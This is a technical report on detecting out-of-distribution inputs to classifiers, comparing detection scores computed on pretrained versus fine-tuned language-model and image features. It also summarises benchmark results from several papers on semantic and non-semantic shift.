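# Task-agnostic and task-specific representations for detecting out-of-distribution inputs

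## Background: kinds of shift, learned features and detection scores

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the distribution behind a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs that do come from it are in-distribution (ID). The model is usually a classifier, such as a network trained to sort film reviews into positive and negative or photographs into a thousand kinds of object. Once it is in use, people can send it anything. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives selfies. Without a detector, the classifier would label each selfie as some dish. A detector should reject the selfie instead, and in a self-driving car it would hand control back to the driver.

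A detector has to measure how much an input differs from the training data, and raw pixels or words are a poor basis for that. Many detectors instead use features (also called a representation), the vector of numbers that a network computes for an input before its final decision. The network may have only general pretraining, or it may have been trained further on the task's labels. General features tend to reveal changes in source, style or length but miss new classes, while features fitted to the labels tend to reveal new classes but miss those other changes.

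### Confident answers to unfamiliar inputs

A classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ raw numbers $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p(y=k\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

A softmax classifier has no output for "none of these", so it divides all the probability among the known classes for any input. The exponential also magnifies small gaps between logits. With two classes, a lead of 3 is enough to give the top class a probability of 95%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits and got an average top-class probability of 91%.

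*Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) explains this with conditional probability. A classifier outputs the probability of a class given that the input is in-distribution (ID). This equals the probability that the input is ID and belongs to the class, divided by the probability that it is ID. If a strange input has a 0.1 probability of being ID and a 0.09 probability of being both ID and a cat, the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.09/0.1, or 90%.

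*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the top-class probability of a ReLU network approaches one as almost any input is multiplied by a growing factor. ReLU units pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero, which makes the network piecewise linear. The scaled input eventually enters a linear region that extends to infinity, where the gaps between logits grow with the factor. The theorem does not directly cover images, because pixel values have a maximum.

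On ordinary image tests, the main cause of failure seems to be overlap, meaning that unfamiliar inputs land on the same final-layer features as the training data. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) measured the causes of failure in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* and found that extrapolation mattered less. They describe a trained network as a filter that keeps whatever separates the training classes and discards the rest. This often helps detection, because an unfamiliar input tends to lack the features that distinguish the classes, so its activations are weak or oddly combined and confidence drops. But if the filter has discarded what made the input unusual, no score computed from the final features can recover it.

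Better models are still overconfident. *ADS-C* (2026) reports a median top-class probability above 0.99999 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. That figure is for ordinary inputs, so it does not measure detection, but it means that a top-class probability of 0.99 is below the median for such a model.

### What a detector adds

A detector assigns each input a single number, the detection score $S(x)$, and compares it with a threshold $\gamma$. If $S(x)\ge\gamma$, the system accepts the classifier's answer. Otherwise it flags the input, which can trigger, for example, a refusal or a human check, depending on how the system is set up. Setting the threshold does not require any out-of-distribution examples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) follows the common practice of setting it so that 95% of ID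 inputs pass.

The two standard measures of a detector are FPR95 and AUROC. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted as normal when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, so random guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

One score can have a better AUROC than another without having a better FPR95. Averaged over five OOD image sets, two of the scores that Sun and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10 had almost the same FPR95, about 38%, but AUROCs of 86.5% and 93.1%. Neither measure depends on how rare OOD inputs are, but in use the proportion of alarms that are false does. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs will raise about fifty false alarms for every OOD input it detects, however good the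 AUROC.

Two papers use the name "FAR95" for different quantities. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, use it for the quantity above. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) uses it for the reverse, the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD ones.

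### Semantic and non-semantic shift

Hsu and colleagues call a shift semantic when the input belongs to a class that was absent from the training labels, and non-semantic when the input belongs to a known class but takes a different form. For a classifier trained on photographs of dogs and cats, a photograph of a fox is a semantic shift and a cartoon of a dog is a non-semantic one. The fox example comes from *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025). A cartoon fox would show both shifts, and *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) accordingly treats them as separate axes.

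Arora and colleagues drew the distinction between semantic and non-semantic shift in text. A sentiment classifier trained on IMDB film reviews, for example, might receive GoodReads book reviews. Words such as "beautifully" still indicate praise, but "book" has replaced "movie" and much of the surrounding text has changed too. This is a non-semantic shift, which they call background shift and many others call covariate shift. Their example of semantic shift is a flight-booking assistant that receives a request for meal vouchers, an intention missing from its list of labels.

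They also gave a reason to expect different detectors to catch different shifts. Split the features of an input into semantic features $\phi_s$, which depend on the label, and background features $\phi_b$, which do not, and assume the two parts are independent. Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(y\mid x)\;\propto\; p(\phi_s\mid y)\,p(\phi_b\mid y)\,p(y)\;\propto\; p(\phi_s\mid y)\,p(y)$$

because $p(\phi_b\mid y)$ is the same for every label and cancels. An ideal classifier's confidence therefore carries no trace of the background. An estimate of $p(x)$, the probability of the input itself, depends on both parts. Real text does not divide so cleanly, and the authors present the split as a simplification.

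They tested the idea on 14 pairs of English datasets, each with one ID and one OOD dataset. For confidence, they fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa as a classifier on the ID data and used its top-class probability. For density estimation, they fine-tuned GPT-2, a model that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and scored each text by how predictable its tokens were on average. Density estimation did better on 11 of the 12 background pairs, often by a wide margin. With short film reviews as ID and Yelp business reviews as OOD, it reached an AUROC of 98.7%, against 57.5% for confidence. The exception was a pair of datasets about whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI as ID, RTE as OOD), where confidence scored higher, at 76.5% against 68.0%.

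Confidence outperformed density estimation on both semantic pairs, by 78.9% to 60.2% with news topics held out of training and by 88.8% to 75.4% with held-out classes of Wikipedia text. Two pairs are not many, but the controlled experiments support the same conclusion. Density estimation improved as the researchers appended more unrelated text to the reviews, and confidence improved as they moved more news topics from the ID set to the OOD set.

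Density estimation's AUROC fell to 19.6%, far below chance, when the OOD examples contained the phrase "and true is true" five times, because repetition is very easy for a language model to predict.

It was unclear how much of this result was due to the features and how much to comparing two quite different models. Chen and colleagues later found a similar reversal when they compared a single model before and after fine-tuning.

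### The same words, used differently

Papers on this subject define "out-of-distribution" (OOD) differently. Most use it to mean "from a new class", according to the survey by Yang and colleagues, and by that definition the GoodReads review is not OOD. Another usage, which Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) call failure detection in *ImageNet-OOD*, counts an image as OOD if the classifier gets it wrong. These definitions reflect a disagreement about whether a detector should flag inputs that the classifier ought to handle anyway, such as known classes under changed conditions, the case considered in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022).

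A test labelled as semantic shift may also contain a good deal of covariate shift. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, researchers often take the new classes from other collections, such as iNaturalist's nature photographs or the Textures set. The source then changes along with the class, and a detector can score well by detecting only the change of source. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built a cleaner test of 31,807 images in 637 new classes, all from the parent collection of the training set. Recent detectors barely improved on plain top-class probability in this test, so it is hard to treat older scores on semantic-shift tests as evidence about new classes.

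Even a careful test can leave it unclear whether an input belongs to a new class or is an unusual member of a known one. In one example from the literature, a classifier trained to separate dogs from vehicles receives a cat. The cat's label makes it a new class, but the network may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case the cat is just an unusual animal.

The formal definitions also differ. The survey by Yang and colleagues defines semantic shift as a change in the label distribution, $P(Y)$, while Tamang and colleagues define it as a change in $P(Y\mid X)$, the relation between input and label. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) defines both semantic and covariate shift by image frequency. A change in the coarse, low-frequency part of the image is semantic, and a change in the fine detail that goes with a given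 coarse part is covariate. Under that definition, a change from one bird species to another that differs only in fine plumage would seem to count as covariate shift. In this report, semantic shift means a new class, and non-semantic shift means the same classes from a different source or in a different style, length or condition.

### Pretrained, fine-tuned and frozen features

In pretraining, a network learns from a large general dataset without labels for its later task. RoBERTa, for example, learned from ordinary text by predicting hidden words. Given a review, it computes a task-agnostic representation, a vector $z$ that reflects many properties of the text, whether or not they are relevant to sentiment.

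Fine-tuning adds a small classification layer on top of the network and continues training on labelled examples of the task. This usually changes the weights inside the network too, so the same review now produces a different vector, called a task-specific representation. Keeping a copy of the original network with its weights unchanged (a frozen model) makes it possible to compute both vectors for every input, but requires running two networks.

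*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses "pre-trained" for a classifier that has already learned the task's labels. This older use of the word can mislead, because the classifier's features are task-specific.

### Three detection scores

The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence, the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

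$$S_{\mathrm{MSP}}(x)=\max_k\, p(y=k\mid x)$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed MSP. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the same paper with giving OOD detection its name. They argued that even a badly inflated probability can be useful for ranking inputs, as long as it tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. It does tend to be lower, and Pearce and colleagues put MSP's AUROC at 75% to 99% across common image tests. MSP needs a classification layer, so a pretrained model without one cannot supply it.

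Mahalanobis distance works on the features directly. Lee and colleagues compute the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class $c$, and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how training features scatter around their own class averages:

$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i,\qquad \Sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

Here $N_c$ is the number of training examples in class $c$ and $N$ the total. The score is minus the squared distance to the nearest class average:

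$$S_{\mathrm{Maha}}(x)=-\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

The inverse matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ scales each deviation relative to how much the training features vary in that direction, so a deviation of 10 counts for little where they vary by 20 and for a lot where they vary by 1. The formula assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance for every class. Lee and colleagues justify this assumption by showing that such distributions lead to a classifier of the softmax form.

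They tested a CIFAR-10 network on photographs of house numbers, with the threshold set so that 95% of ID images passed. MSP caught 32% of the house numbers, and plain Mahalanobis distance caught 55%. A fuller version, which slightly perturbs each input and adds up weighted distances from several layers, caught 96%. Hsu and colleagues point out that the layer weights came from a validation set that included OOD examples. A deployed detector would rarely have such examples.

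The k-nearest-neighbour distance drops the Gaussian assumption. Sun and colleagues scale every feature vector to length one, measure the ordinary distance from the test input to every training example, and take the $k$-th smallest:

$$S_{k\mathrm{NN}}(x)=-\lVert z^*-z_{(k)}\rVert_2,\qquad z^*=\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert_2}$$

where $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest training vector, also scaled to length one. They used $k=50$ on CIFAR-10. A statistical test had shown them that the features of each class were not in fact Gaussian, and on the same network their score cut average FPR95 from 37.9% for Mahalanobis distance to 29.2%. The average conceals a split. Mahalanobis distance was better on three of the five OOD sets, house numbers among them (9% against 28%), but on photographs of places it let through 84%, against 48% for nearest neighbours.

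Both distances can be computed in either representation, so researchers can compare representations by keeping the formula fixed and changing the features. The Mahalanobis distance uses the task's labels to compute the class averages, even when the features come from a frozen model that was never trained on those labels. The nearest-neighbour distance uses no labels beyond any used to train the features.

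### An invented example in two representations

The following numbers are invented, except for the two average lengths. Chen and colleagues report that film reviews average 19 tokens in the SST-2 dataset and 230 in IMDB.

For example, a sentiment classifier might be trained on short reviews. The general features record length, with a mean of 19 tokens and a standard deviation of 8, and a faint trace of sentiment, with class averages of +0.1 and −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. The tuned features record only sentiment, but they separate the classes clearly, with averages of +1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Tuning removed length because it did not help distinguish praise from complaint. We also assume that length and sentiment are uncorrelated, so squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of squared deviations, each measured in standard deviations.

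Input A is a positive review of 230 tokens, with a sentiment of 0.1 in the general representation and 0.9 in the tuned one. Input B is a 20-token sentence that states a film's running time and expresses no opinion, so its sentiment is 0 in both representations. A is a non-semantic shift, while B is a semantic shift because it belongs to neither of the two classes.

| Input | Squared distance, general features | Squared distance, tuned features |
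|---|---|---|
| A: long positive review | ((230 − 19)/8)² + ((0.1 − 0.1)/1)² ≈ 696 | ((0.9 − 1)/0.2)² = 0.25 |
| B: short neutral sentence | ((20 − 19)/8)² + ((0 − 0.1)/1)² ≈ 0.03 | ((0 − 1)/0.2)² = 25 |

If the training features are Gaussian, a threshold that accepts 95% of normal reviews falls at a squared distance of about 6 in the general features and about 4 in the tuned ones. With these thresholds, the detector using general features flags only A, and the one using tuned features flags only B. Adjusting the threshold would not fix either detector, because the input each one misses is closer to a class average than most of the training data.

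MSP agrees with the tuned distance on both inputs. With these class averages and this spread, the gap between the two logits is 50 times the tuned sentiment, so A gets a probability of practically 1 and B gets exactly 0.5. The two scores disagree further out. An input with tuned sentiment 3, beyond anything in the training data, has a squared distance of 100, so Mahalanobis distance flags it, but its MSP is practically 1, so MSP does not.

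## How fine-tuning changes what a detector catches

In 2023, Chen and colleagues measured this trade-off in a real language model by computing the same detection scores on its features before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning made the detector much better at catching new classes and much worse at catching known classes from a new source. Unlike in the earlier comparison by Arora and colleagues, the model and the score stayed the same, so the difference must come from how fine-tuning changed the features.

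### Eight pairs of datasets

The researchers fine-tuned a copy of RoBERTa-base, which has 110 million parameters, on each of eight ID datasets. They trained each copy for five passes through the labelled training data and kept the version that classified best on validation data. They averaged all results over five random seeds. They used the final-layer vector of a special token at the start of each text as features, the same vector that the classification layer takes as input.

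Four of the pairs have a non-semantic shift. SST-2 and IMDB both contain film reviews labelled positive or negative, but the IMDB reviews are longer and more professional. The Twitter and Jigsaw datasets both contain comments labelled for toxicity, but Jigsaw's come from Wikipedia. Each of the four datasets served once as ID data, with its partner as the OOD data.

The other four pairs have a semantic shift. News Category (NC) and AGNews sort news by topic, and the researchers used five NC topics and four AGNews topics as ID and the rest as OOD. ROSTD and CLINC contain requests to a digital assistant, sorted by intent. Their OOD examples are requests that the datasets mark as fitting none of the known intents. In all four pairs, the average lengths of ID and OOD texts differ by at most two tokens, so length is little help in telling them apart.

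The table shows FPR95, the percentage of OOD inputs accepted as normal. The nearest-neighbour score used the ten closest training examples.

| ID data | OOD data | Mahalanobis, pretrained | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | Nearest neighbour, pretrained | Nearest neighbour, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | 0.0 | 91.3 | 0.0 | 87.9 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 1.5 | 47.8 | 1.5 | 56.8 |
| Twitter | Jigsaw | 44.4 | 88.5 | 33.1 | 83.7 |
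| Jigsaw | Twitter | 73.7 | 96.3 | 80.0 | 95.6 |
| **Non-semantic average** | | **29.9** | **81.0** | **28.7** | **81.0** |
| NC | other topics | 90.1 | 58.2 | 84.6 | 56.5 |
| AGNews | other topics | 87.6 | 64.1 | 81.9 | 60.6 |
| ROSTD | unknown intents | 31.3 | 1.1 | 18.5 | 0.7 |
| CLINC | unknown intents | 73.3 | 12.3 | 70.7 | 13.5 |
| **Semantic average** | | **70.7** | **33.9** | **63.9** | **32.8** |

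The direction is the same in all eight pairs and for both scores. A detector that guessed at random would get 95% on this measure, because it would accept OOD inputs as often as ID ones. By that standard, fine-tuned features are almost useless for telling IMDB reviews from SST-2 ones, or tweets from Wikipedia comments. Pretrained features are not much better than guessing on new news topics. Fine-tuning helps there, but the detector still accepts more than half of the inputs on new topics.

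The result of Arora and colleagues also held on the same benchmark. Scoring texts by how well GPT-2 predicts them did better than top-class probability on non-semantic shift (65.8% against 88.9%, where lower is better) and worse on semantic shift (93.4% against 56.9%). Mahalanobis distance in RoBERTa's pretrained features did better than the GPT-2 score on both.

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, independently found that pretrained features outperform fine-tuned ones when the domain changes.

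### Other models and other ways of reading the features

Chen and colleagues repeated the Mahalanobis comparison with BERT, an earlier model of the same kind, and with RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million parameters, and found the trade-off in both. The fine-tuned features performed almost identically in all three models, with an FPR95 of 81% to 85% on non-semantic shift and 33% to 35% on semantic shift.

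Results with the pretrained features varied much more between models. Under non-semantic shift, the detector missed 61% of OOD inputs with BERT and 59% with RoBERTa-large, about twice the figure for RoBERTa-base. Fine-tuning raised the miss rate by about 25 percentage points in those two models and by 51 in RoBERTa-base, so the headline result comes from the model with the largest effect. The researchers attribute RoBERTa-base's lead over BERT to more diverse pretraining data, but that can't fully explain it, because RoBERTa-large was trained on the same data and did barely better than BERT.

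The method of turning a text into one vector (pooling) also matters. Replacing the first token's vector with the average of all token vectors in the last layer lowered the pretrained features' FPR95 on semantic shift from 70.7% to 56.4%. Averaging over the first and last layers lowered it to 47.5%, but raised FPR95 on non-semantic shift by about six points. The fine-tuned features, at 33.9% on semantic shift, were still better, though the gap had shrunk from 37 points to 14.

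So more than half of the pretrained features' apparent weakness on new classes came from taking them from a single token. A likely reason is that nothing in RoBERTa's pretraining pushes the first token to summarise the sentence, as Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*. But averaging the tokens discards differences between them that could reveal an unusual text, a problem that *AP-OOD* (2026) tries to fix.

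### What the features lose during fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning removes information about general properties of a text, such as its length, that are unrelated to the label but would reveal a change of source. They checked this with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's features while the network stays unchanged. If a probe does well, the features contain the property in a readable form.

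They chose two probing tasks from *What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018). One measures what the features retain about length, by using them to place a sentence in one of six length ranges. The other, called bigram shift, measures what they retain about word order, by using them to tell whether someone has swapped two neighbouring words, as in "What you are doing out there?"

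RoBERTa-base was then fine-tuned on SST-2 and measured at intervals. As the model got better at classifying sentiment, both probes became less accurate, and the AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews also fell. Similar trends were reported on the other non-semantic datasets.

Earlier work from the same group shows how much was left at the end. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, probed RoBERTa models that they had already fine-tuned on SST-2. From the usual final-layer vector, the length probe was right 48.6% of the time, where always choosing the commonest range would give about 20%. They then averaged the vectors of all tokens in all layers of the same models:

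| Measured on RoBERTa fine-tuned on SST-2 | Final vector of the first token | Average over all tokens and layers |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-length probe, accuracy | 48.6% | 91.3% |
| Bigram-shift probe, accuracy | 74.9% | 88.4% |
| Detection of IMDB reviews, AUROC | 69.9% | 97.6% |

The fine-tuned network still computes the length of a text and most of what is needed to recognise an IMDB review, but this information is hard to find in the final vector, which detectors usually use. The averaging raised AUROC for semantic shift by less than half a point on each of two datasets.

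Mosbach and colleagues had already found this loss of word-order information in an independent study. Fine-tuning RoBERTa-base on SST-2 lowered accuracy on bigram shift by an average of 7.2 points in the upper half of the network and 2.4 points in the lower half. Fine-tuning on CoLA, a dataset for judging grammaticality, raised it by 5.4 points in the upper half. This fits the idea that fine-tuning keeps the information a task requires, since word order matters much more for grammar than for sentiment. However, they used linear probes, and they caution that a drop in accuracy could mean either that the information is gone or that a linear classifier can no longer extract it.

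*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) argues that when an image classifier is trained on a single domain, training on labels does not reward it for preserving a property that all classes share. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves a version of this for an idealised form of training.

But a task that doesn't reward keeping a property doesn't necessarily reward removing it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports experiments in which probes recovered a linguistic property about equally well whether or not the training task required it. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020) found that most of the linguistic structure in BERT survives fine-tuning, with changes about as small as the differences between random seeds. Those probes mainly tested for syntax, so the results don't contradict the drop in length accuracy, but they are evidence against the idea that fine-tuning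 removes everything irrelevant to the label.

### Why the probing result is a correlation

Chen and colleagues showed that two probe accuracies and one detection score fall together during fine-tuning. Anything else that changed steadily over the same period would also correlate with the detection score. For example, fine-tuning pulls the training examples into tight clusters by class, and the researchers' plots show IMDB reviews becoming almost indistinguishable from these clusters. This clustering could make detection worse even if exact sentence length played no part.

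The length probe's accuracy is also weak evidence of whether the features retain the large difference in length that would expose an IMDB review. Conneau and colleagues built the probe from sentences of 5 to 28 words, divided into six ranges of about four words each, whereas IMDB reviews average 230 tokens. A vector could be too imprecise to separate a 12-word sentence from a 16-word one and still separate 19 tokens from 230.

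A probe also cannot show that anything depends on the information it finds. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by deleting properties from BERT's features and measuring how well the model could still predict words. A probe could identify the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, but deleting that information left word-prediction accuracy at about 94%, the same as before. Deleting detailed parts of speech, which a probe could read with 90% accuracy, cut word-prediction accuracy to 12%. Deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 56%, so most of the drop came from losing the parts of speech.

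The equivalent test would be to remove information about length from the pretrained features and see whether IMDB reviews become harder to detect. Chen and colleagues did not run this test. Their closest experiment restrained fine-tuning so that it changed the features less, which recovered some of the lost detection performance. This is better evidence of causation than the falling curves, but restraining fine-tuning preserves many properties at once, so the result cannot show which of them the detector depends on.

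### How much of the effect is length

Length could explain the most striking numbers in the benchmark. With SST-2 as ID data, a detector using pretrained features let through 0.01% of IMDB reviews, and with IMDB as ID data, it let through 1.5% of SST-2 reviews. The two sets of reviews differ so much in length that a detector that only counted words would probably do well too.

The toxicity datasets are closer in length, at 17 tokens for Twitter and 68 for Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments, and pretrained features did far worse on them. Pretrained features missed 44% of Wikipedia comments when tweets were the ID data, and 74% of tweets when Wikipedia comments were. Tweets may be harder to detect because many Wikipedia comments are as short as a tweet, while few tweets are as long as a typical Wikipedia comment.

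Fine-tuning still made detection worse on both toxicity pairs, by an average of 33 points, compared with 69 points on the two film-review pairs. The film-review pairs therefore account for about two-thirds of the average effect.

Another test by Chen and colleagues also points to text length as a factor. They used SST-2 as ID data and six datasets from other tasks as OOD data, including questions, image captions and news discussions. In five of the six, the average text has between 10 and 48 tokens. The detector using pretrained features, which had caught practically every long film review, missed 36% of the OOD texts on average, even though none of them were film reviews. With fine-tuned features, the average was 49%.

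### Larger language models

RoBERTa is small by current standards, and larger models show only part of the same pattern. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA, a family of text-generating models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. For semantic shift, they used half of the banking intents in CLINC as ID and the other half as OOD, and split the travel intents the same way.

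Fine-tuning again helped with new classes. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it reduced the FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance from 57% to 23% on banking and from 68% to 5% on travel. Scale also helped. The 65-billion-parameter model reached 26% on banking and 18% on travel without fine-tuning, so a large enough model may need the labels less.

Fine-tuning did not harm detection when the OOD texts came from other tasks. With SST-2 as ID data, the 7-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of about 99% before and after fine-tuning. The reason may be how Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it. They froze the original weights, trained small added matrices, and taught the model to write out the class name. When they replaced the model's word-prediction layer with a classification layer, as is usual with RoBERTa, detection was consistently worse.

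These results don't show whether fine-tuning makes large models unable to detect purely non-semantic shift. The SST-2 tests excluded IMDB because both datasets are about sentiment, and the remaining OOD texts differed from film reviews in both task and source.

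## The case for general pretrained features

If fine-tuning removes information a detector needs, one remedy is to classify inputs with the fine-tuned model but compute the detection score with a frozen copy of the pretrained model. Supporters of this approach argue that general pretraining already separates inputs from different domains (sources with their own style and subject matter) in feature space, and that training on labels removes this separation.

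Uppaal and colleagues made this case for text in 2023. In December 2025, *Domain Feature Collapse* added a mathematical argument that a classifier trained on a single domain will lose the features that identify the domain.

### Frozen and fine-tuned RoBERTa compared

Earlier text detectors usually started from a model fine-tuned on the ID data, and Uppaal and colleagues asked whether that step was necessary. They froze RoBERTa-base, computed Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances using its first-token vector, and did the same with three versions fine-tuned for ten epochs, or passes through the training data. The first used ordinary cross-entropy training, which rewards a high probability for the correct label. The second had extra word-prediction training on the task's texts before the same fine-tuning. The third added a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls examples of a class together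 and pushes different classes apart.

The main ID dataset was 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts to online discussion groups sorted by topic. The table shows the FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance, in percent. The last column is the best of the three fine-tuned versions.

| ID data | OOD data | Frozen | Best fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.0 | 8.7 |
| 20 Newsgroups | MNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.0 | 15.6 |
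| 20 Newsgroups | RTE (sentence pairs) | 0.0 | 24.8 |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB (film reviews) | 1.2 | 15.0 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Multi30K (image captions) | 0.0 | 16.7 |
| 20 Newsgroups | NewsCategory (news items) | 0.0 | 21.9 |
| 20 Newsgroups | CLINC (requests to an assistant) | 0.0 | 18.9 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 0.4 | 61.8 |
| NewsCategory | held-out NewsCategory classes | 93.9 | 46.7 |

The frozen model outperformed the fine-tuned versions in the first eight comparisons. With RTE as the OOD data, it accepted none of the OOD texts, while the best fine-tuned version accepted about a quarter.

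The researchers class the seven 20 Newsgroups pairs as semantic shift because the OOD texts come from datasets with different labels, but the source changes too. An image caption looks nothing like a newsgroup post, so a perfect score is evidence that frozen features can separate sources, but not that they can separate topics. Text length probably helps again, since the frozen model perfectly detected every OOD set except IMDB, which has the longest texts.

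The IMDB and SST-2 pair is a cleaner test of non-semantic shift, and the gap was widest there, at 0.4% for the frozen model against 61.8% for the fine-tuned one. The frozen model did worse with the nearest-neighbour score, accepting 21% of SST-2 reviews, but the best fine-tuned version still accepted 74%.

Fine-tuning did not always do this badly. Uppaal and colleagues also tested a contrastive method that Zhou, Liu and Chen designed for OOD detection in 2021. It accepted 0.5% of the image captions and assistant requests and 1.5% of the SST-2 reviews, but 31% of RTE. So some of the damage depends on the training objective, although no objective matched the frozen model on every dataset.

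### One cluster per domain, or one per class

To explain the result, the researchers measured angles between feature vectors. Dispersion is the average angle between the centres of different classes. Compactness is the average angle between an example and the centre of its own class. The fine-tuned figures below describe the features after one epoch of cross-entropy training.

| ID data | Dispersion, frozen | Dispersion, fine-tuned | Compactness, frozen | Compactness, fine-tuned |
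|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 1.5° | 91.0° | 4.3° | 19.6° |
| IMDB | 0.6° | 87.0° | 6.1° | 21.8° |
| NewsCategory | 3.1° | 88.7° | 9.2° | 33.9° |

In the frozen model, the class centres are closer to each other than a typical example is to its own centre. The twenty newsgroups therefore overlap almost entirely, and the whole dataset forms one narrow cluster. Because the training features vary so little, a text from outside the dataset has a large Mahalanobis distance even if its features fall only slightly outside that cluster.

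One epoch of fine-tuning splits the cluster by class. The class centres end up roughly at right angles to one another, with the examples scattered about 20° around each. This helps classification, but the normal data now covers much more of the space. According to Uppaal and colleagues, a text from another domain tends to fall between the classes it most resembles, where it is harder to distinguish from an atypical member of one of them.

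The angles can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also measured how much further OOD texts lie from the nearest class centre than ID texts do, on average. With IMDB as ID and SST-2 as OOD, this gap grew from 8.4° after one epoch of cross-entropy training to 15.8° after ten, yet the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.951 to 0.893. Detection can worsen even as the average gap grows if the two groups also spread out and overlap more.

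On the same pair, FPR95 rose from 0.4% in the frozen model to 25.4% after one epoch of fine-tuning and 61.8% after ten. Classification accuracy was 93.8% after the first epoch and 93.9% after the tenth, so the last nine epochs made detection much worse while barely improving accuracy. Uppaal and colleagues recommend stopping early for this reason. The case for early stopping is weaker on 20 Newsgroups, where going from one epoch to ten raised accuracy from 79.1% to 85.8% and FPR95 on RTE from 22.1% to 28.5%.

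### New classes and classification accuracy

The last row of the first table shows the opposite result. The researchers divided the NewsCategory dataset into ID and OOD classes, keeping near-duplicates such as "Arts" and "Arts & Culture" together. The two sets differed in topic but not in source or style. The frozen model's Mahalanobis AUROC was 0.550, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.877 after fine-tuning. The single narrow cluster that separated ID data so well from other sources also contains the new topics.

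Mahalanobis distance understates the frozen model's performance on this pair. With the nearest-neighbour score, the frozen model's AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.925 after fine-tuning. This is probably because texts on the same topic still lie close together even when the topic averages nearly coincide. But the nearest-neighbour FPR95 was 84.5%, so at a practical threshold the frozen model still missed most texts on new topics.

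Frozen features were also poor for the classification task itself. Uppaal and colleagues trained only a linear classification layer on top of the frozen network, using 20 Newsgroups. Even with the extra word-prediction training on the task's texts, accuracy reached only about 61% after 100 epochs, compared with 86% after ten epochs of full fine-tuning. These figures come from a small 2019 model, so they are more useful for understanding where the argument began than for judging what frozen features can do now.

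### Frozen image features

For images, detection could rely much more on a frozen model. *Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Generic Representation* (Vojíř, Šochman and colleagues, 2023) introduced GROOD, which uses the image half of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions. GROOD leaves CLIP unchanged and fits two simple classifiers to its features. One is linear, and the other assigns each image to the class whose average features are nearest. GROOD then models the pair of scores for each class as a two-dimensional Gaussian and flags images that fit it poorly.

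With CIFAR-10 as ID data, GROOD had an FPR95 of about 1% or less on six of eight OOD sets, including house numbers, textures and photographs of places. It also detected new classes of everyday objects, with an AUROC of 94.2% when 20 Tiny ImageNet classes were ID and the other 180 were OOD. The best earlier method in the comparison had an AUROC of 83.0%.

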